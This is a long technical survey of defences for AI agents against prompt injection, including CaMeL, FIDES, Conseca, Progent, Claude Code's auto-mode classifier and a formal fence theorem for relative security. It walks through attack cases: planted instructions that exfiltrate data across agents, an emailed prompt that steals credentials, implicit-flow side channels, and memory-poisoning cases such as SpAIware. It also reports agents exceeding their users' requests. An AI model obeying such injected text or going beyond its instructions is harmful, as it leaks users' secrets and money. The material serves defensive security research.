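Alice's payment policy can catch an unfamiliar account number, but she cannot write a policy that ensures a summary is accurate. The stranger's email could cause the quarantined model to leave out a customer's complaint, or to report that Alice owes £400 to a supplier she has already paid. If her policy allows payments to trusted accounts, the £400 will go out.

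Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use an agent that gathers invoices to show why this kind of failure does limited harm. A malicious file can trick the quarantined model into classifying it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by submitting an invoice. With separation, the attacker can still send false invoices, a risk businesses faced long before they used language models.

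An attacker can also use a false summary to target Alice herself. Willison warned in 2023 that hostile text might persuade a user to copy scrambled private data into a website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests screening the agent's answers for suspicious instructions. That might catch crude attempts, but it would be another detector that an attacker could get past.

The stranger may also be able to choose between actions already in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that under CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which branch of a program runs but cannot create a new branch. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to cancel an order if the supplier reports a delay. The program needs a branch that cancels the order, and anyone whose email passes for the supplier's can trigger it. When Alice reviews a program, she should assume that a stranger can trigger any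 branch that depends on his text.

### Leaks through the program's behaviour

Tags follow data from one variable to another, but information can also leak through the path a program takes. For example, a program might post a routine notice on a public page only if Alice's contract is worth more than £1 million. The notice contains no text from the contract, yet anyone who sees it learns something about the contract's value. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow.

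Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper demonstrated side channels of this kind against CaMeL itself. Tallam and Miller describe three observable signs that can depend on a secret: the number of times a loop repeats, whether an error occurs, and how long a step takes. One observation usually reveals little. A loop that repeats between 0 and 31 times reveals at most five bits, but an attacker who only wants to know whether Alice will accept an offer needs just one bit.

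*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a formal example of such a leak. A plan without branches is safe under CaMeL-style tags, but a plan with a branch leaks with the same tags and monitor. Even the plan without branches can leak through refusals if an attacker sees the arguments of a refused request, which may reveal information about the user's private notes. An attacker who sees only the name of the refused tool learns nothing.

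CaMeL has a STRICT mode that also tags values according to the branches they depend on. In the public notice example, everything inside the branch would carry the contract's tags, so the policy could refuse to post the notice. Garby and colleagues argue that gaps remain. The interpreter tags a variable only when it changes it, but a variable that stays the same can also reveal a secret. They add that the interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether a policy blocked one attempt reveals a single bit, and repeated attempts can reveal many. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival system, but the problem of the unchanged variable has been known since the 1970s.

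FIDES deliberately does not block implicit flows. It aims for explicit secrecy, which prevents private data from flowing directly to places where an attacker could read it, but does not prevent the attacker from inferring things from the sequence of tool calls. According to Costa and colleagues, blocking implicit flows as well would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. For example, Alice's assistant could not fetch a web page after opening her inbox.

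### Wrong labels at the source

All these checks depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. If Alice pastes part of the stranger's email into her request, the privileged model treats his instructions as hers, a problem Willison raised when he first proposed the pattern. The same problem arises when a harness inserts a compaction summary as a user message.

In FIDES, a developer has to decide how to label the results of every tool, either as a whole or field by field. For an email, the time of arrival comes from Alice's own mail server and could count as trusted, while the subject and body come from the sender. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it would count as untrusted, so a forgotten label would inconvenience Alice rather than put her money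 at risk.

A file can contain untrusted text even if the user supplied it. Alice may have put every document in her invoices folder herself, for example, but her suppliers wrote them. Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for data from uploaded files, which would keep that data out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each using GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, another searched a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

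The coordinating agent and the database agent handled the planted text as data, and their programs did not change. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

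The researchers gave these agents no policies beyond the fixed plan. A policy that checked where the address came from would probably not have helped, because the messaging agent now treated the address as its user's own. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a protocol, multi-CaMeL, in which one agent sends another its instructions and its data through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the trusted instructions, and the data keeps its labels.

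### Use in products

It is hard to establish which products use these designs. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, says that no mainstream harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, but cites no documentation from their makers. His article is undated. It cites a study from April 2026, so it was written then or later, but it may already be out of date. Most of these products are coding tools, so the list is little evidence about assistants in browsers and email programs. Sophos also sells the kind of monitoring that he recommends companies use in the meantime.

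There are a few signs of adoption elsewhere. Archestra, which makes an agent platform, promotes the dual-LLM pattern on its website. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but don't name a product. Neither example shows that a widely used agent runs a complete version of one of these designs, but McKerchar's statement is too weak to rule it out.

Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Willison called his own 2023 proposal "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. He was more hopeful about CaMeL, which he considered the first credible defence that did not just add more AI. But CaMeL requires users to specify and update security policies, and he doubted that most people could do this well.

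*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed plan has another drawback. Programs often fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a missing software package or a changed service interface, and an agent that cannot revise its plan then has to stop. Tests can miss this weakness, since only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan or policy.

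If a supplier stops attaching invoices and sends a link to a payment page instead, Alice's program will find no account number and pay nothing. The assistant could read the email and write a new program, but then whoever wrote the email could influence what that program does.

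## Who decides what is allowed once the task is under way?

A monitor enforces its policy, whether good or bad. Neither Alice's request to pay whatever is due nor the rules she wrote last month cover whether the assistant may open her supplier's new payment page. A model could read the supplier's email and write a new rule, but this carries the same risk as letting it write a new program. Alice could also decide herself, as long as the assistant doesn't ask so often that she stops reading the questions.

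### Rules written in advance

A static policy applies the same rules to every task. Alice can read it before the assistant starts work, and nothing in her inbox can change it. But an action that is right for one task may be wrong for another. Deleting emails is fine if she asked the assistant to clear out old newsletters, but not if she asked for a summary.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two static policies on a simple Linux agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14 of 20 file and email tasks over five trials. With a policy that forbade every change, it completed none, because every task required it to write something. A policy that forbade only deletion let it complete 12.2 tasks but did not stop it from taking other inappropriate actions.

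More detailed rules can still block actions the user wants and allow actions an attacker has influenced. Xiang and colleagues give the example of `send_money`, a payment tool in AgentDojo. CaMeL's policy for it allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user and may see everything in the call. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address, the policy refuses because the account number comes from the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web, where an attacker can inflate it. The policy allows that payment because it checks where the recipient came from but not where the amount came from.

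The stricter rule from Nikolaou and colleagues, which also covers the amount, would stop the inflated price and the correct one alike.

### A policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for every task. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some trusted context, such as the user's name and the addresses in her mailbox, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like and why. Ordinary software then checks every action against this policy. The agent can read whatever it needs for the task, so Conseca works with existing agents more easily than a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

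In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. Written as a Python function, the resulting rule for sending email is roughly this:

```
def may_send(sender, recipient, subject, body):
    return (re.search(r"alice", sender)
            and re.search(r".*@work\.com", recipient)
            and re.search(r".*urgent.*", subject))
```

A separate rule forbids deleting email, because the task doesn't involve it.

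A hijacked agent could not use the email tool to send Alice's mail to an ordinary outside address. But it could send any text to any colleague, because the rule ignores the body and the agent can meet the subject condition by writing "urgent" itself. Python's `re.search` accepts a match anywhere in the text, so `bob@work.com.example.net` would also pass unless the pattern marks the end of the address.

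According to the rationale Conseca's model generated for this rule, the recipient must be one of the work users in the email list, but the pattern accepts everyone at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to notice such mismatches. Developers can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, though few users could spot a missing end marker in a pattern.

To test whether the policies fitted the task, the researchers planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the permissive static policy. The test was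 small, with one planted message, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

Conseca's protection depends on what the developer counts as trusted. The prototype trusts email addresses and the names of files and folders. These help the model write a narrower policy, but an email address can contain an instruction, and so can a file name if the agent saves attachments under the names senders gave them.

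The user's own request may not be safe either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed a prompt to an employee and persuaded them to run it. The prompt included ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A policy derived from that request would probably have permitted the theft, because the user appeared to have asked for it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the theft.

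Even with an honest user and correct labels, Conseca cannot write a precise policy for "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The model that writes the policy does not see the email, so it has to guess what the manager wants. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it may allow a reply that is harmless on its own even when the agent has already sent a thousand.

### Updating the policy as the agent works

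*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the policy change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions on the arguments. The system checks the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

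In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do what a particular email says. Progent's model writes a first policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. The email contains a to-do list with instructions to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model therefore proposes rules for reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting messages. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails then turns out to contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

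Before any change takes effect, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the solver finds a call that P′ allows and P blocks, the change is an expansion, and Progent sends it for approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion, even though the number of recipients stays the same. Restricting messages to the user's Slack name narrows the permissions, so it needs no approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

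The solver can determine whether a change adds permissions, but not whether the user wants them. The to-do list and the malicious email both arrive as text from a tool and both lead to a request for more access, so somebody still has to distinguish between them. Progent can refuse every expansion, accept every one, accept those for chosen tools, or ask a person. If it refuses all of them, the agent in the example can find the to-do list but cannot act on it.

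Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a person would not have to answer many questions. But they had already allowed the agent to use non-sensitive, read-only tools, so it needed to request fewer permissions, and few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan. An agent debugging unfamiliar software might ask much more often.

Automatic narrowing can also go wrong. After the first expansion, the agent in the example can post to anyone on Slack. If an attacker had falsified the directory entry, the model might restrict posting to the attacker's name, and the solver would accept the change. The change would grant no new permission, because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker, but it would block messages to the correct recipient.

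*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. Xiang and colleagues make a similar criticism. Both appear to describe an earlier version without the solver check. The check addresses the criticism only if a person or a fixed rule decides whether to allow expansions of the policy's permissions. When Progent accepts every expansion, the model that read the hostile text still determines the policy. Shi and colleagues used this setting for most of their tests, and attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in those tests.

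### Why fixed plans break

In a March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their policies. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The agent calls the address it had planned to use, but the service replies that the address has been retired. A useful agent would read the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that reads the reply, while an agent with a fixed plan could only repeat the failed call.

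A second agent has to find out why a service keeps crashing. Its initial policy lets it read the source code and run tests. It discovers that the crash happens only in the live system and that the evidence is in a log file it isn't allowed to open. The contents of that log determine which files it needs next. A developer could add branches to the plan for a few likely problems, but nobody can list in advance every file an investigation might require.

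The paper proposes an architecture with four main components:

- The orchestrator, usually a language model, writes a plan for completing the task and a policy stating what the agent may do.
- The approver reviews the plan and the policy, and can refer unclear cases to the user.
- The executor, usually another language model, turns the plan into tool calls.
- The enforcer checks each call against the policy, then runs or refuses it.

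The executor receives the result of each call and reports back to the orchestrator, which may revise the plan or the policy. In Alice's case, the executor would report that the supplier's email contains a link instead of an account number. The orchestrator might then propose opening the payment page and adding a rule that permits it. If the approver agreed, the enforcer would allow the call.

In CaMeL, results can't change the plan. Allowing them to creates what the position paper calls a security paradox. The agent can then respond to what it learns, but some of that is untrusted text, which can influence the policy meant to guard against it. The enforcer may check every call correctly against that policy and still permit the attacker's action, as Progent did after compaction.

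### May a model approve the change?

Xiang and colleagues think some of these decisions need a model. A simple program can detect that the agent is trying to replace one billing address with another, but it cannot easily tell whether the new address serves the user's task or brings in a risky source of data. However, a model that reads outside text can be manipulated by it. They therefore propose giving the model no raw outside text, only a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, and having it answer one narrow question about them.

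One proposal takes as many decisions as possible away from the model. The agent states which instructions it intends to follow, and software traces each one to its source by matching the words. The software can then block instructions from outside text or ask the user about them, and a judge model decides only when asking the user constantly would be impractical. This depends on the agent reporting its intentions accurately. A fully compromised agent could leave an injected instruction out of its report, so the method only guides the agent unless the software also refuses any action that isn't based on an approved instruction.

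In another proposal, a model writes a small program to check the result of a step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue cell of a table with the right heading. Hidden instructions elsewhere on the page would then have no effect, but the program would still accept a false number in the right cell.

Narisetty and colleagues object to using a model as the judge, arguing that the field has learned "that the gate must not be a model". They also think a policy written by a model is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that people can verify a reference monitor. In Progent and Conseca, ordinary software checks each tool call against the policy, so the gate is not a model at that point. The disagreement therefore matters most for changes to the policy, because a model that can rewrite the rules can allow a call without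 controlling the gate.

Restricting what the judge sees makes it harder to persuade, but it doesn't help the judge recognise a lie. Suppose the proposed change is to add account 12345678 as the supplier's new account. The record contains none of the stranger's arguments, but it does contain his number. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for systems that see only text applies here too, and turning the text into a record cannot raise it. Let T be a genuine notice, F a forged one, and s the step that turns text into a structured record. Then

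d(s(T), s(F)) ≤ d(T, F)

where d is the total variation distance. Removing information can leave the two equally easy to tell apart or make it harder, but never easier. To help the judge, the harness has to add facts that the stranger cannot write, such as whether Alice has ever paid this account or whether she confirmed the change by phone.

An attacker may also be able to put persuasive text in the record, because a file name, web address or software package name can contain a sentence. Narrower fields limit what an attacker can do with them, but many useful changes involve these kinds of names.

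Xiang and colleagues accept that a model in this position rules out a complete formal guarantee. They argue that a general-purpose agent should instead make easy attacks fail and difficult ones require substantial resources. This is a reasonable aim for decisions that no fixed rule can make, but not for a decision that could lose Alice her whole bank balance.

The two positions can be combined if fixed rules limit what the judge can allow. Progent supports general policies that people write by hand and that apply throughout the task. If one of these forbids a call, no rule written by a model can allow it. Alice could let a judge decide whether an invoice looks routine while the bank still enforced her list of payees and her £500 daily limit. Even if the stranger controlled every answer the judge gave, Alice could lose at most £500 a day, and only to payees on her list.

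### A judge that never reads tool results

Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this idea of a constrained judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow most harmless actions, including reading files and editing those in the project folder, and a language-model classifier judges the rest.

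The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the results of those calls, where an injection would normally arrive. It also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it can see that the agent is trying to send passwords and that the user never asked it to.

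The classifier does not see the agent's messages or the tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a reliable list or made it up. But Anthropic found that adding the messages and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean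 up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

These errors happened even though the classifier never read the untrusted text. Withholding that text protects the classifier from one kind of manipulation, but it still has to infer how much a vague request permits. Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to attack the classifier, and then strengthened it. Its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement supports the claim that such a classifier makes attacks harder, but the remaining misses support Narisetty and colleagues' reluctance to rely on one as the gate.

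### Approving a tool or approving a call

Alice can approve actions herself, as long as the harness shows her the real arguments and holds each action until she answers. Products sometimes act before the user has answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, an attacker could add a settings file to a shared project, and the file could contain a command that ran when Claude Code started. Claude Code read the file before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so refusing could not stop the command. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before it reads such files.

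Each approval also has to be tied to the specific action the user approved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows this with an assistant that reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and sends it. Suppose each approval lets the assistant use the email tool once, with any arguments. A stranger's email tells the model to send a confidential contract, and Alice approves the reply "Tuesday at three suits me". If the model sends the contract after she approves the reply but before the reply goes out, the monitor allows it. Sending the contract uses up her approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she approved.

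If her approval covers one exact call, the monitor compares the recipient and text with what she saw. The contract doesn't match, so it isn't sent, and the reply goes out as planned.

The paper's formal model shows that approving the exact call still leaves a small leak. If the private text matched the approved reply, the monitor would allow the injected call, and the message would go out slightly earlier than planned. An attacker who could measure the timing would learn that the two texts were identical. This hardly matters for a long contract, but it could matter for a secret with only a few possible values, such as "yes" or "no".

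Coding agents often let users approve much more than one call at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written their own rules permitting certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A user who writes such a rule to avoid repeated questions about harmless scripts also approves any script in that language that an attacker gets the agent to run.

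### Approval fatigue

People write such rules because agents ask for approval too often. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, except for a few classed as safe. Anthropic reports that users became less attentive within weeks. It first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and more recently 97%.

Users approve most single commands, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This suggests that they do consider some questions, and that they pay less attention to the constant requests about single commands. The high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are safe and deserve approval.

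Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

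Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, since a second check adds little when the person doing it has stopped reading the commands.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default setting, also designed and paid for the study. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because a model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't.

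Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to make more actions safe without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut them by 84% in the company's own use. The harness prompts the user only when the agent tries to write outside the project folder or contact a new website, and the user loses little by ignoring a harmless command inside the sandbox.

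Some people cannot judge the questions. A programmer may understand a command that deletes every file of a certain type, but Alice may not. For people like her, Anthropic recommends fixed boundaries without exceptions. In its desktop product Claude Cowork, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

Alice has to answer other questions herself, however good the model is. Xiang and colleagues mention a request to summarise all urgent emails, since only the user knows what she considers urgent. They suggest that the assistant ask such questions at the start and learn from the answers, as a new employee would. The assistant can use what it learns to guide its work, but a rule that widens its permissions should take effect only after Alice has seen it.

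Alice can choose which decisions to review herself. If she were asked about every email, she would soon click "approve" without reading, but she might have only one new supplier a month. If the harness shows her the new supplier's account number and asks her to compare it with one the supplier gives her by phone, she has a reason to read it and a way to find out if it is false.

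## What can be proved about an agent whose model may misbehave?

Phoning the supplier protects Alice from one false account number. Before she connects her inbox, she also wants to know that no email can make the assistant give away her secrets. Testing cannot show this, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible email. Such a proof needs a definition of security, and the usual definition does not suit an assistant that answers strangers.

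### Why noninterference is too strong

The classical definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer set out in 1982. It requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Let Act(r) be the text that an attacker supplies in a run r of the agent, and let Obs(r) be what he sees the agent do. Noninterference requires that for any two runs, even if their secrets differ,

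Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ⟹ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with the times she is free. The same request gets one reply if she is free on Tuesday and another if she is busy. Because the reply depends on her private calendar, the assistant violates noninterference even though it does what Alice wants. To satisfy noninterference, it would have to send the same reply whatever her calendar contained.

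Declassification relaxes the rule with a release policy, which states what private information may go out. Such policies can specify what an agent releases, who may release it, and where and when (*Agent libOS*, 2026). But Alice would need a different policy for each task, since the agent may release her free times in a reply about a meeting but not in one about an order. If her policy is too loose, it will permit disclosures caused by an injection as well as the ones she intended.

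Another approach, robust declassification, requires that an attacker cannot influence what the agent releases. The calendar assistant fails this requirement too, because a stranger's request triggers its reply. It would pass if someone explicitly endorsed the test that recognises a meeting request.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, by Brijesh Dongol, avoids the release policy by comparing the real agent with a reference agent. Both agents run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which is fixed before they read any untrusted text. The reference agent's model uses untrusted text as data but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

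A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same text but sees different things, so he can tell two possible secrets apart. Let Sec(r) be the private data that the plan reads in run r. Suppose two runs of the real agent leak:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Relative security then requires two runs of the reference agent, v₁ and v₂, that start with the same memory and trusted inputs as r₁ and r₂ respectively and satisfy

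Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁), Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂), Act(v₁) = Act(v₂) and Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂)

The definition requires that if the stranger can write an email that distinguishes two of Alice's possible secrets through the real agent, he can also write one, possibly different, that distinguishes them through the reference agent. If a hidden instruction makes the real agent send Alice's free times, the agent still meets the definition, because the stranger could have learned them by asking for a meeting. If the instruction makes it send a password reset code from its memory, the agent fails the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

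Allowing a different email makes the definition too permissive in some cases. Suppose the plan lets a caller guess Alice's PIN and tells him only whether he is right, but an injection makes the assistant send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, the reference agent's answers differ if the caller guesses one of them, so the definition accepts the injection, even though the planned answer would have revealed only one bit. Dongol therefore also defines uniform relative security, a stricter test that the PIN attack fails because the reference agent's email may depend on the attacker's text but not on the secrets.

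Relative security also makes it easier to work out how much an agent can disclose. If a designer shows that the reference agent reveals only Alice's free times, the same limit holds for the real agent.

### A leak and a fence

In an example called Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The assistant also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. The attack goes as follows:

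1. The assistant reads the account number, say 1111, from a trusted source.
2. It reads the stranger's email, which contains hidden instructions to send the number to his website.
3. The model obeys and requests a page from the stranger's site, with the number in the address. The monitor allows the request, so his server receives 1111.
4. The assistant writes the summary and shows it to Alice.

If her number had been 2222, the same email would have sent him 2222. These two runs form a leak. The stranger sees nothing from the reference agent in either case because it never fetches anything, so relative security fails.

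Fenced Summariser has the same plan but a different monitor. The monitor keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use, and refuses any call to a tool outside C. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set F from C:

C ← C \ F

C starts as {Inbox, Fetch}, and F is {Fetch}. Reading the email in step 2 removes the fetch tool, so the monitor refuses the request in step 3 whatever number it contains. The stranger sees nothing, and Alice still gets her summary. This removal of tools, which Dongol calls a fence, is a simple form of David C's rule that a model should lose privileges when it reads a stranger's text.

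A plan can also include a step that locks the email tool. Three more examples show why the position of this step matters.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected email can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the stranger's email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle Fence | Read the stranger's email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, read the stranger's email, read a secret | Nothing |

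Under Middle Fence, the agent may still leak data from an earlier session. It loses the tool before it reads the secret, but its memory may already hold older data, which the model can send while it still has the tool.

Relative security comes from research on processors, which run some instructions early to save time. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to extract secrets. A programmer can stop such a leak by putting a barrier just before the code that causes it. In an agent, an injection can make the model issue a leaking call at any point after the model reads it, so the barrier has to take effect no later than the first time the model reads untrusted content.

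### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure under these conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted text.
- Nothing later in the run gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call, and the agent does not store its result.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The call can contain any secret, but neither the secrets nor the monitor's answers can affect when the model makes it.
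- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach him, but not their timing or any refused requests.

The theorem then covers every plan that finishes, and every choice of which text the model obeys and when. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor refuses it without changing anything the attacker can see, while the reference agent waits. On every other step, the two agents do the same thing. The attacker therefore sees exactly the same thing in both runs.

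The schedule condition makes this model weaker than the adversary in the test of Alice's rules, who could inspect a secret before deciding what to do.

An assistant that handles new mail every day must eventually get its tools back. In an example called Stale Loop, each day's trusted report restores the email tool while yesterday's message is still in the model's context. The model can then obey yesterday's message and send out today's report. A session fence returns the tools only when the harness starts a new model session with an empty context. The theorem extends to such loops if the model cannot keep obeying injections forever. Otherwise, the plan could stop making progress.

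The condition about single calls also matters, because an injected program that can change the plan's variables can replace the text of an email the plan was going to send anyway. The fence does not prevent this, since the plan itself makes the harmful call. Dongol proves a version for whole programs, but it requires a sandbox that discards their changes and a fence that covers reading as well as sending. If the fence did not cover reading, a program could fetch one of two pages depending on a secret, and the owner of the pages could learn about the secret by seeing which one was fetched.

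For attackers who can measure timing, the theorem holds only if the secrets do not affect which steps the plan takes.

### Twenty-five example agents

Dongol analysed 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the security of the other six depended on conditions such as what the attacker could see. Many of the "secure" results cover only one or two particular attacks. The development takes about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle checked them all, but Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe a real product correctly.

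One of the agents that leaked was limited to one email per run. The stranger sent a meeting request that also asked for a reset code. The model emailed him the code first, which used up the limit, so the monitor blocked the planned reply. The limit prevents the leak if the plan sends its own email before reading the stranger's, because the monitor then blocks any further email.

Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, cannot guarantee security against a worst-case model if the original text is recoverable, because the model can read the text as if it had no marks. A designer can prove that an agent relying on marking is secure only by assuming that the model respects the marks, which is the behaviour in doubt.

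The dual-LLM pattern leaked Alice's notes when the quarantined model saw both the notes and the stranger's email, because the model could quote the notes in a reply that the plan then sent. CaMeL-style tags prevented this leak by blocking every reply based on the notes, including legitimate ones.

Dongol also built simplified models of reported attacks. In one, Alice asks an agent to look at problem reports on a public GitHub project, and a stranger's report makes the agent publish her private data in a proposed code change. Revoking the tool for proposing changes stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from proposing fixes.

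In another attack, a malicious server puts instructions in the description of one of its tools. The fence then has to revoke every tool except the one that sends to Alice's chosen recipient. If it revoked only the malicious server's tools, the instructions could still make the model send her message to the attacker through her trusted mail tool.

### What a real deployment has to guarantee

The theorems describe a product only if its software meets seven assumptions.

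| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change a step | An ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step |
| Complete mediation | The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time | An agent with a browser that the monitor does not control |
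| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | A harness that loads an outside server's tool descriptions before the monitor starts |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or public log that shows the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the effects of internal steps, including showing the user a reply | Microsoft 365 Copilot before the EchoLeak fix, when images in its answers could send data out |
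| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model keeps from untrusted text | ChatGPT's long-term memory in the SpAIware attack |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to a source that the plan trusts | A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers |

In SpAIware, an attack Johann Rehberger reported in 2024, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that instruction into every later conversation, and its answers then included images whose addresses carried the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model, the remedy is to treat the memory as untrusted text, so that loading it raises the fence.

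A compaction summary that a harness inserts as a user message could also violate the assumption about trusted channels. Tool calls can run in parallel without breaking complete mediation, as long as the monitor receives the requests one at a time.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, which includes the usual agent loop and most coding agents. Such an agent has no plan fixed before it first reads untrusted data, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The proof also excludes multi-agent systems, side channels, mistakes in the plan itself, and tools whose answer depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

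Relative security covers only leaks. If an injection makes the assistant pay the stranger £400 whatever Alice's secrets are, he learns nothing about them, so the payment does not violate relative security.

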